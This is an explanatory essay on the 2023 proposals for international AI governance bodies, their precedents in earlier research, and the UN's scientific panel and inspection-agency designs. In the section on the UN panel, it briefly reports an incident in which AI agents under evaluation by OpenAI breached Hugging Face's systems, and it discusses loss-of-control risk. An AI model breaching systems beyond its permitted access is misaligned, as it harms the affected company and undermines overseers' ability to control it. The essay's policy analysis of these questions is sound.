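# How earlier research shaped the 2023 proposals for international AI institutions

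## The 2023 proposals and the research that came before them

Between about March and December 2023, companies, scholars, politicians and the United Nations published calls and designs for international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the proposals took an existing organisation as their model, usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the European physics laboratory CERN. Few of the ideas were new. Since about 2013, a small and scattered literature had been proposing AI treaties, inspectorates, expert panels and joint laboratories, and many of the bodies that made headlines in 2023 have a counterpart in that literature. It is harder to establish whether the later authors had read the earlier work.

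"Institution" needs a broad meaning in this field. Lawyers define an intergovernmental organisation precisely. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, require a founding agreement under international law, at least three members (sometimes two) and an organ with a will distinct from that of its members. An informal group such as the G7 does not meet these requirements, but it does set norms for AI. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in their literature review *International AI Institutions*, include treaty organisations, treaty secretariats and informal groups of states. Their usage suits the 2023 proposals better because many of them left the legal form open.

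### The organisations that served as patterns

Six existing organisations recur in the debate, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, draw on all of them:

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an assessment panel, a body of experts that reports to governments on the state of knowledge without prescribing policy.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to make sure that states do not divert material to weapons.
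- CERN is a particle-physics laboratory that its member states, most of them European, fund and run together.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel and monitors whether states put them into their own law.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and many states outside it adopt its standards too.
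- Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is a public-private partnership that pays for vaccine innovation and negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries.

By the end of 2023, Siegele, in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, named three preferred templates: ICAO for setting standards, CERN for research and the IAEA for policing. All three had modest beginnings. The IAEA worked out of a Vienna hotel until 1979, and ICAO held decades of discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, called such analogies a useful start but warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

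### The sequence of 2023

In March, the astronomer Martin Rees and two co-authors used an article in the *Hindustan Times* to ask the G20 to set up an international panel on technological change. The idea of international control reached a wider public in mid-April, when the *Financial Times* ran an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups. Hogarth wanted companies to slow the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and accept some government oversight, according to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). He also suggested placing some kinds of AI research "in the hands of an intergovernmental organization", a line Wright (2023) highlighted in *The world's very big AI test*.

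Days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in *The Economist*. They called for a neutral, non-profit agency in which governments, companies, universities and civil society would look for technical and political ways to keep AI safe. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they offered as precedents the IAEA, which has rights of inspection, and ICAO, a milder alternative.

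Industry joined the discussion in May, when Marcus and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both testified at a US Senate hearing. In *Controlling AI* (2023), Marcus recalls that Altman told him beforehand that he supported an international agency and then, to Marcus's surprise, told the senators the same. On 22 May, Altman and two colleagues published a version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It called for "something like an IAEA" with power over any AI effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but efforts below the threshold would be exempt from such rules.

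In a statement at the end of May, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior UN officials led by Mary Robinson, urged countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty founding an AI safety agency. They also wanted benefit sharing, which means passing the gains from advanced AI, as money or access, to people and states that did not build it.

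According to Marcus, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called in early June for both a CERN and something like an IAEA for AI. On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he would react favourably to a UN agency for AI and suggested the IAEA as a model (Lederer, 2023, *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies*). According to Global News, he added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency.

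In July, Ho and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published the first systematic comparison of possible institutions for advanced AI, setting out four and the difficulties of each. A week later, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named as possible models three organisations that do very different things, the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC. Five weeks earlier he had named only one. He also announced an advisory board to work through the options.

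Two more designs appeared in August. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and nine colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification in *International governance of civilian AI*. An international body would certify that a country's AI regulation meets agreed standards and would leave the inspection of firms to that country. Maas and Villalobos explain that other states would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for three regimes in *The AI power paradox* (2023). "Regimes" is political scientists' term for the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states come to share on an issue. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* describes the three as a scientific body like the IPCC, an arms-control arrangement between powers such as the United States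 and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to manage disruption as financial authorities do. The arms-control arrangement depends on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

Governments acted in the autumn, more cautiously than the spring proposals had recommended. In October, Xi Jinping announced a Chinese Global AI Governance Initiative, the G7 released guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and Guterres launched his High-Level Advisory Body on AI (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomed the international efforts already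 under way but did not create an agency. In the same weeks, governments founded the first safety institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks.

The advisory body published its interim report in December 2023. Its 39 members left open how closely international AI institutions should be linked, but they assumed there would be more than one. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats that assumption as a sign of a wider change. According to the paper, the search for a single institution had faded within a year of OpenAI's post, and many people instead expected a regime complex, meaning three or more regimes on the same issue with overlapping members and interactions that may cause problems. The choice between one institution and several goes back to an older argument between centralisation,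 which puts an issue under one umbrella body, and fragmentation, which leaves it to a patchwork of bodies that differ in scope, membership and often rules. The single agency still did not exist in July 2026, when Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, described that month's UN meetings in Geneva as a chance to begin building one.

### The earlier literature

Grant Wilson proposed an Emerging Technologies Treaty in 2013. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research, in AI or another dangerous field, gave reasonable grounds for concern. If it did, states would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it. Daniel Dewey discussed a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, but admitted that it might be politically impossible. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a global watchdog with the authority to stop unlawful attempts to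 build AGI. Kemp and colleagues proposed a set of three bodies: an expert panel, a UN research organisation and a coordinator for international AI law. Philipp Slusallek, the scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argued for a "CERN for AI" whose members would share data and knowledge freely.

Maas and Villalobos describe all of these. Their review includes somewhere between two and three dozen proposals from before 2023, enough to cover most of the later designs but few for an academic field. International lawyers, security scholars, computer scientists and people who worked on catastrophic risk wrote these early proposals and published them in the journals and think-tank series of their own disciplines.

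Nobody seems to have measured who read this work, so any account of its small audience is partly guesswork. Marcus, who proposed a CERN for AI in the *New York Times* in 2017, says the proposal met with relatively little response. Six years later, he got a hearing in the Senate for a similar idea. The main change in between was in the technology. Before ChatGPT, there was very little advanced AI for an inspectorate to inspect. Guterres told the Security Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and that generative AI had shocked even him, though he had followed the subject for years.

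Maas and Villalobos found that most of the literature was vague about the specific attributes an institution would need, so an official looking for a draft mandate would often have found only a name and an analogy. They also observed that states in recent decades have tended to extend existing norms and adapt existing bodies before founding new ones.

Some governments did take an interest despite the general neglect. In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI along the lines of the IPCC, which became the looser Global Partnership on AI. The US National Security Commission on AI, an official body, proposed a coalition of democracies on emerging technology in its 2021 final report.

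### Two maps of the proposals

Ho and colleagues first identify eight functions that might need to be performed at the international level. They sort these into two groups, one concerned with research and the spread of technology and the other with making and enforcing rules. They then bundle the functions into four model institutions. Two of the institutions' names contain the term "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

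| Group | Function | Model institution | Existing efforts in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and diffusion | Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project | None listed |
| | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU |
| | Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None listed |
| | Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative | None listed |
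| Rulemaking and enforcement | Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ISO and IEC |
| | Support the implementation of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None listed |
| | Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None listed |
| | Control inputs such as compute, data and models | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Export controls on semiconductors |

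The OECD is a group of mostly rich economies, the ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency, and ISO and IEC write technical standards. The last column is stronger evidence of the need for new effort than any argument in the text. It shows that existing bodies were holding discussions and writing standards, but almost nobody was helping countries apply a standard or checking whether they did.

The paper also rates each function against four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making AI safe, and managing geopolitical risk. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs are rated a plain "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Both place heavy demands on states, and according to the paper, consensus is likely to become harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Perhaps surprisingly, safety research is rated only "maybe" for making AI safe, partly because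 a new laboratory could draw researchers away from the companies that build the models. The scheme is tentative. The paper does not claim that the list of functions is complete or that their grouping is the best one, and it allows that existing organisations could take on the roles.

The review by Maas and Villalobos, from the Institute for Law & AI, is wider and less selective. It divides the field into seven models:

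1. scientific consensus-building
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting
3. coordination of policy and regulation
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions
5. stabilisation and emergency response
6. international joint research
7. distribution of benefits or access

Under these headings the two authors collect 35 organisations that the literature commonly cites as examples, 24 more that it had mostly overlooked, and 49 proposals for new AI institutions. The overlooked examples include the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the procedure by which the World Health Organization declares an international health emergency. Some groups of authors supply several of the 49 proposals. Ho and colleagues appear under five of the seven models, all except political consensus-building and emergency response. Emergency response has few proposals beyond a foresight observatory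 and Bremmer and Suleyman's stability board. Enforcement has many more, because so many writers had asked for an IAEA for AI.

Maas and Villalobos look almost entirely at proposals for *new* institutions. They mention other approaches, such as relying on domestic laws with effects abroad, applying existing international law or adapting existing organisations, but supporters of these approaches barely appear among the 49. Treating the review as a record of the whole earlier debate would therefore overstate how much that debate favoured new agencies.

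### Telling descent from resemblance

When two texts propose the same body, the best evidence that one drew on the other is a citation, a shared author or a recorded meeting. Ho and colleagues, for example, cite a 2018 article by Nicolas Miailhe that called for an intergovernmental panel on AI, and a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. Dafoe co-wrote both the study and the paper that cites it. In their acknowledgements, Ho and colleagues also thank a seminar that discussed early work for the paper in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The 2023 texts also share authors with one another. In its reference for the certification proposal, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists Reuel, who wrote with Marcus in April; Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie, who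 co-wrote the July paper; and Villalobos.

Links of this kind vary in strength. A citation proves that an author knew of a text, but not that the text shaped the design. The conversation between Marcus and Altman shows that Altman liked the idea of an agency in May 2023, but does not show where he first encountered it. OpenAI's post thanks Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Helen Toner, who had all worked on AI governance, so earlier research could have influenced the post through them, though the acknowledgements do not show which ideas did.

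Often two texts are alike simply because both copy the same older organisation. Some years before OpenAI's post, Nindler proposed an international enforcement agency for safe AI research, with the IAEA as a precedent. He gave his agency a mission that repeats the IAEA's founding statute almost word for word, with "artificial intelligence" in place of "atomic energy". OpenAI also wanted something like an IAEA. The two plans resemble each other because both resemble the IAEA, and OpenAI could have written its post without ever hearing of Nindler.

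Some similarities are only superficial. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, and Trager and colleagues gave their body almost the same name, with the same initials, IAIO. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation would start as a fairly informal forum for discussion, whereas the one Trager and colleagues proposed would certify countries, and those that failed would lose market access. The name is an obvious one for an international AI organisation, so on its own it is no evidence that Trager and colleagues borrowed anything.

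## Scientific panels to assess AI

A scientific panel requires much less of governments than an inspectorate or a joint laboratory, because it makes no rules, inspects nobody and usually does no research of its own. Governments have created two such panels for AI since 2023. The hope is that governments that disagree about policy will at least argue from the same facts.

### How the IPCC works

Almost every proposal copies the IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Governments nominate experts and help define the questions. The experts then assess the published research and write a report, and governments approve its summary for policymakers. According to Ho and colleagues, state representatives and scientists go through the summary line by line, and any change to the wording must be consistent with the full report.

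The IPCC aims to make its reports "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". For example, it can report how much warming to expect from a given path of emissions, but it does not tell governments which path to choose.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The assessment that Ho and colleagues mention took 234 scientists from 66 states, who drew on 14,000 papers. But a government that has approved a summary line by line will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later.

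### The panel that France and Canada wanted

Canada and France, which chaired the G7 in 2018 and 2019 respectively, used their presidencies to promote an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Some researchers were also arguing for such a panel. Nicolas Miailhe (2018) wanted a large, worldwide group of experts to inform talks between governments and prepare the way for global governance of AI. Kemp and colleagues (2019) proposed a panel alongside two other bodies. Maas and Villalobos report in *International AI Institutions* that this panel would have measured and forecast progress in AI, studied its effects, and published an assessment every three years, with quick reports on special issues in between. Three years is about half the IPCC's cycle, presumably because AI changes faster than the climate does.

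The plan failed in the G7 in 2019. The G7 works by consensus, and the United States refused to agree, preferring to leave the subject to the OECD. Canada and France settled for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began work in June 2020 with the United States among its members and its secretariat at the OECD. GPAI ran expert working groups, and Ho and colleagues count the reports of the one on responsible AI among the early efforts to build consensus. But GPAI did not publish regular, comprehensive assessments, as an IPCC for AI would have, and China was not a member. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work.

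The panel failed in 2019 because its sponsors had taken it to a forum where one government could stop it, so its failure did not show that experts were unable to assess AI.

### What the 2023 versions added

Several 2023 proposals changed the forum or the subject. Rees and his two co-authors addressed the G20, which includes China and India, and wanted a panel on technological change in general. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology, which would cover search engines, online banking and social media as well as large language models. They hoped it would have enough leverage to persuade companies to share important data.

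Ho and colleagues, by contrast, confined their Commission on Frontier AI to advanced systems. They argued that some risks may require international action before they materialise, and that governments can hardly prepare without a widely accepted account of where AI is heading. Because there was little research for the commission to summarise, they thought it might have to stimulate some by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It might also have to write a "Conceptual Framework", like that of IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, to give scattered researchers a shared vocabulary. They thought the aim worthwhile but doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus, and suggested that the pace of change might call for less formal advisory panels with less political authority.

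The scientific body in Bremmer and Suleyman's scheme would advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is. Its reports would also inform negotiations, including those proposed elsewhere in the scheme. In October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an independent, expert-led panel on AI safety, again modeled on the IPCC.

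Geoff Mulgan and colleagues departed furthest from the IPCC. Maas and Villalobos list six activities for their Global AI Observatory:

- a standardised global database of AI incidents
- a registry of crucial AI systems
- a shared body of data and analysis on the key facts about AI
- working groups on the effects of AI in critical areas
- help with legislation, including model laws
- an annual report on the state of AI, to organise a global debate

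The working groups and the annual report are familiar from climate science. The incident database and the registry differ because they would collect information as well as summarise published research. Drafting model laws comes close to prescribing policy, which the IPCC avoids.

The failure of 2019 gets little attention in this literature. Ho and colleagues knew of Miailhe's article, but they introduce the proposals for a panel as recent and list GPAI as an existing effort without mentioning that it replaced a panel the United States had blocked. Maas and Villalobos record GPAI's origins but do not explain why the plan changed, and they do not include an American refusal among the objections to panels that they collect. Their accounts of the designs by Bremmer and Suleyman, Bak-Coleman, and Mulgan give no sign that these writers discussed the failure either.

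### The two panels that governments created

The International AI Safety Report dates from the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dates from August 2025. Both borrow from the IPCC, but neither gives governments the power of approval they have in the IPCC.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
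| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Role of governments in choosing people | Nominate experts | Nominate an advisory panel | Appoint the 40 members in the General Assembly |
| Who settles the text | Experts, with line-by-line government approval of summaries | The chair and the independent experts | The members |
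| Rhythm | Six to seven years | About one year | One year, with thematic briefs in between |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the report. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The interim version gave the chair ultimate responsibility for its contents. The first full edition followed in January 2025, in time for a summit in France.

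The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the advisory panel. The experts kept full discretion over the text. They found that AI was improving faster than many specialists had expected, and that methods of managing its risks were getting better but remained insufficient. The United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists China among the advisory countries, but not the United States. According to the same article, the British government commissioned the report and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. The series therefore depends heavily on one country's willingness to keep funding it.

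This arrangement looks similar to the less formal panel that Ho and colleagues suggested in case their commission proved too cumbersome. Bengio co-wrote their paper and later led the report, so there is a documented link between the two. The link is weaker evidence that the paper influenced the report's design, because the governments at Bletchley agreed on a report before Bengio took charge of it. The report's focus on safety is closer to what Suleyman and Schmidt asked for two weeks earlier, but the timing alone does not show that they influenced it.

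The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to a recommendation by the advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and settled the details eleven months later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs as it sees fit. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

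Guterres chose his 40 candidates from more than 2,600, according to the Inquirer. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States objected. An American official said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese and two German members. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

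The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. A few days later, governments discussed it in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the same resolution created. The report's main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its conclusion that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today, let alone more capable ones. Although the members did not predict a severe loss of control, they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

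The combination of regular assessments and quick briefs is almost exactly what Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2019, but on a faster timetable. UN negotiators may not have taken it from them, however. The IPCC also publishes special reports between its main assessments, and it may have been the model for both.

### How the objections have held up

Huw Roberts argued in 2023 that AI was not ready for an equivalent of the IPCC, because the IPCC had followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. Roberts added that scientists agreed much less about some risks of AI than about climate change. One reply is that a panel can help create the missing science, as Ho and colleagues suggested. Another comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which describes an "evidence dilemma" in its preliminary report: policymakers need evidence but may get it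 too late to act. Twenty years of preparation would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

Experience since then supports Roberts on the science but not on the timing. Bengio's team published its first full report 14 months after Bletchley. The UN panel produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting, with a three-day gathering in person and more than 60 online. Both could therefore write a report without two decades of groundwork. But the UN panel's report has 386 references, some of them companies' own web pages and policy documents, compared with the IPCC's 14,000 papers. Its members also say they cannot yet draw confident conclusions on important subjects, including the effect of AI on jobs, whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy, and how far AI helps people outside governments to make biological weapons.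 They listed many instruments for governing AI but found little evidence that these work.

A panel that reports disagreement as well as consensus can still be useful in these conditions, and the UN panel's members interpret their mandate as covering both. Earlier assessments of the kind Roberts found missing are also accumulating, and the UN panel cites one of them, the International AI Safety Report.

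Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who supported a panel, pointed out that people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, whereas climate researchers have rich data and understand the main mechanisms well. Time alone will not solve this problem, and the objection has proved the strongest of the three. According to the UN panel's members, the companies that build frontier AI largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In 2025, 91% of notable AI models came from the private sector. The General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand anything from these firms. Its task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", so it may never see results that companies do not publish.

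Mulgan's observatory would have partly solved this problem, because its registry and incident database would have produced information that did not depend on academic publication. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The UN panel can use these sources, but it would still depend on companies for most information about what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released.

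The third worry was politicisation. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between experts and the governments that would act on their findings. They warned that governments would nominate the experts under the IPCC's procedure, and that AI had no robust scientific discipline like climate science to hold political interests in check. The issue also divided negotiators at the UN. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The result favours independence, since governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year but do not approve the reports. Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the UN panel also has no plenary of member states to set its rules of procedure. Because governments could not agree on detailed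 principles, the resolution does not specify how the panel is to make its rules.

Companies are another possible source of pressure. Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology firms, yet Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at an American one. The panel also relies on voluntary contributions, and its secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. This is one outlet's investigation, and a tie to a donor does not prove that the donor changed a finding, but the accusation could still damage a panel whose main asset is its independence.

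Some critics doubt that neutral language is possible. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. The criticism applies more to the definition than to the rest of the report, where the panel's members write that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

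The American objection is the clearest case of politicisation, and the buffer between experts and governments did not prevent it. The same opposition was enough to stop a panel in 2019 but not in 2026, because the General Assembly can outvote a single member and the International AI Safety Report does not need every government's support. American absence is still a drawback. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Many of the companies whose test results the panel would like to see are also American.

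In late 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is working on its next annual report, which is due to inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The members' terms run until February 2029. The General Assembly may decide before then whether the panel continues in its present form, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens in September 2027.

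## An international inspection agency for AI

The UN's scientific panel depends on whatever AI companies choose to publish or share, whereas an international inspectorate could examine the companies directly. The phrase "IAEA for AI" is ambiguous. It suggests such an inspectorate, but the IAEA also does other jobs, and few of the people who use the phrase want an AI agency to do all of them.

### Four meanings of an "IAEA for AI"

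The IAEA is best known for its inspections. States declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations against what they find on site. The agency also publishes safety standards for reactors and radioactive material, most of them advisory. It promotes peaceful use by helping countries apply nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation.

The IAEA cannot stop a nuclear programme by force. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, and the Council decides whether to act. Some writers who took the IAEA as a precedent still wanted their AI agency to shut down projects itself.

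A call for an IAEA for AI can therefore mean a team of inspectors, a standards body, a programme for spreading the technology or something close to a police force. Marcus and Reuel cited the IAEA as a precedent in April 2023, but their agency would mainly convene experts and develop tools. *International AI Institutions*, the review by Maas and Villalobos, therefore lists their proposal under norm-setting. It lists OpenAI's proposal, which cited the same precedent a month later, under enforcement.

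### The early enforcement agencies

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) looked for ways to avoid an AGI arms race between states, companies and lone developers. They preferred a joint UN project to build the world's only AGI, but they thought the world was not ready to cooperate so closely, so they proposed a global watchdog.

The watchdog would track the AGI programmes of states and companies and enforce a treaty on safe development. It would have jurisdiction over all nations and could intercept unlawful attempts to build AGI, then freeze or end them without anyone else's consent. These powers would apply only to AGI. It would draw on its members' cybersecurity systems and intelligence services, but its loyalties would be global.

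Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy mentioned the IAEA only briefly, as a history to learn from. They considered a watchdog less likely than a joint project, because it is easier to bring people together to build something than to create a group that tells everyone else what not to do. They did not explain how the agency would find a hidden project, saying only that rogue developers would be harder to monitor than states or companies, but not impossible. They also suggested the option of a "Nanny AI", a machine that would watch AGI development worldwide and delay it, but acknowledged that this had its own risks.

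A year later Turchin and colleagues (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, surveyed many ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. One was a UN-backed control agency. Maas and Villalobos quote their description of it as "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Turchin and colleagues listed supercomputers, chip factories, programmers and even electricity as things governments might restrict. They saw an obvious weakness in any freeze, since others could take advantage if the larger countries stopped. They also cited a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that proposals for draconian surveillance make safety efforts look like the problem, which is hard to reconcile with proposing a world government for AI.

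The enforcement agency that Nindler proposed in 2019 was closer to existing international law. According to Maas and Villalobos, it would support a treaty on safe AI research and draft the safety protocols. Nindler's precedents were the IAEA's inspections and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which monitors the world for nuclear explosions. In extreme cases the Security Council could back the agency with military force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision, so in practice force would be available only against countries that matter less to the development of AI.

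*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) began with the legal problem that countries may regulate AI differently, but harmful systems will not stay within one jurisdiction. It proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, the most carefully limited of the early designs. In Maas and Villalobos's summary, the agency would have a narrow set of norms and a graduated approach to enforcement. The main red line was the weaponisation of AI, which Chesterman defined narrowly to cover lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and broadly to cover any AI system that poses a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable.

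Most of the agency's daily work would be setting safety standards, collecting and sharing information about "rogue" AI, developing the forensic skill to identify who was responsible for it, and giving early warning of emergencies. Chesterman also copied the IAEA's management structure, in which a board of governors supervises the agency continuously because the general conference of all members meets only once a year.

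### The agencies proposed in 2023

Klein and Patrick (2024) attribute the proposal for an "IAEA for superintelligence" to OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Besides inspections and audits, the three wanted the agency to have the power to test whether systems complied with safety standards and to set requirements for how securely developers kept them. The Elders proposed a more diplomatic body, the International AI Safety Agency, based on a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It would keep AI within safety protocols and ensure that its use respected international law and human rights.

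Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI policy, was more specific about how inspectors would work. Under his plan, Collaborative Handling of Artificial Intelligence Risks with Training Standards (CHARTS), an international agency would check how developers trained their models, using mechanisms built into chips and site visits. The campaign group PauseAI wanted developers to need an agency's approval before deploying a system or beginning a training run above a certain size.

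Guterres supported the idea without choosing among these powers. So did his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, according to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, a Yale journal article that opposed the plan. The article recommended separate AI initiatives within existing UN agencies, because a broad organisation with no specific mandate would have to manage the competing priorities of a divided membership.

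The table compares the main designs. A dash means that Maas and Villalobos mention no such function in their summary.

| Agency | Inspection | Safety standards | Peaceful use | Power to stop projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global watchdog (2018) | Tracks state and company programmes | Enforces a treaty on safe AGI | Left to a joint UN project | Intercepts, freezes or ends them |
| UN-backed control agency (2019) | Tight and swift control | – | – | Contains AI as a world government would |
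| Nindler's enforcement agency (2019) | Modelled on nuclear inspections | Drafts protocols | Part of its mission | Security Council force in extreme cases |
| Chesterman's agency (2021) | Forensics and shared information | Draws them up | – | Graduated enforcement of red lines |
| OpenAI's authority (2023) | Inspections, audits and tests | Tests compliance | – | Restricts deployment |
| The Elders' agency (2023) | Modelled on the IAEA | Safety protocols | Shares benefits with poorer countries | – |
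| Guest's agency (2023) | Chip mechanisms and site visits | Standards for training | – | – |

Sanctions, shown in the last column, changed most between the two periods. In 2018 and 2019 the proposed agencies could shut a project down, in some versions with armed backing. By 2023 the usual sanction was a limit on deployment. Inspection plans, by contrast, became more concrete, probably because frontier AI now came from a few companies with large data centres, whereas inspectors in 2018 would have had trouble deciding which sites to visit.

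Promoting peaceful use was the IAEA's original purpose and many states' main reason to join, but only one of the four newest designs in the table, The Elders', kept a version of it. Other 2023 proposals assigned the sharing of AI's benefits to a separate body.

### Which of the agencies are related

The early proposals' links to one another are better documented than their links to OpenAI's proposal. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy introduce their watchdog by citing a 2016 working paper by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. That paper recommended either central control of superintelligence or a monitoring regime that would identify harmful applications of AI and intercept them before deployment. The watchdog is recognisably a version of this regime. Turchin and colleagues in turn cite Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy.

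The 2016 work is connected to the 2023 proposals through Dafoe, who also co-wrote the July 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues. That paper describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that might check compliance through self-reporting, monitoring of practices within countries, or detection and inspection of large data centres. This design is much less strict than the 2016 regime. Maas and Villalobos note that Guest based his plan on an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

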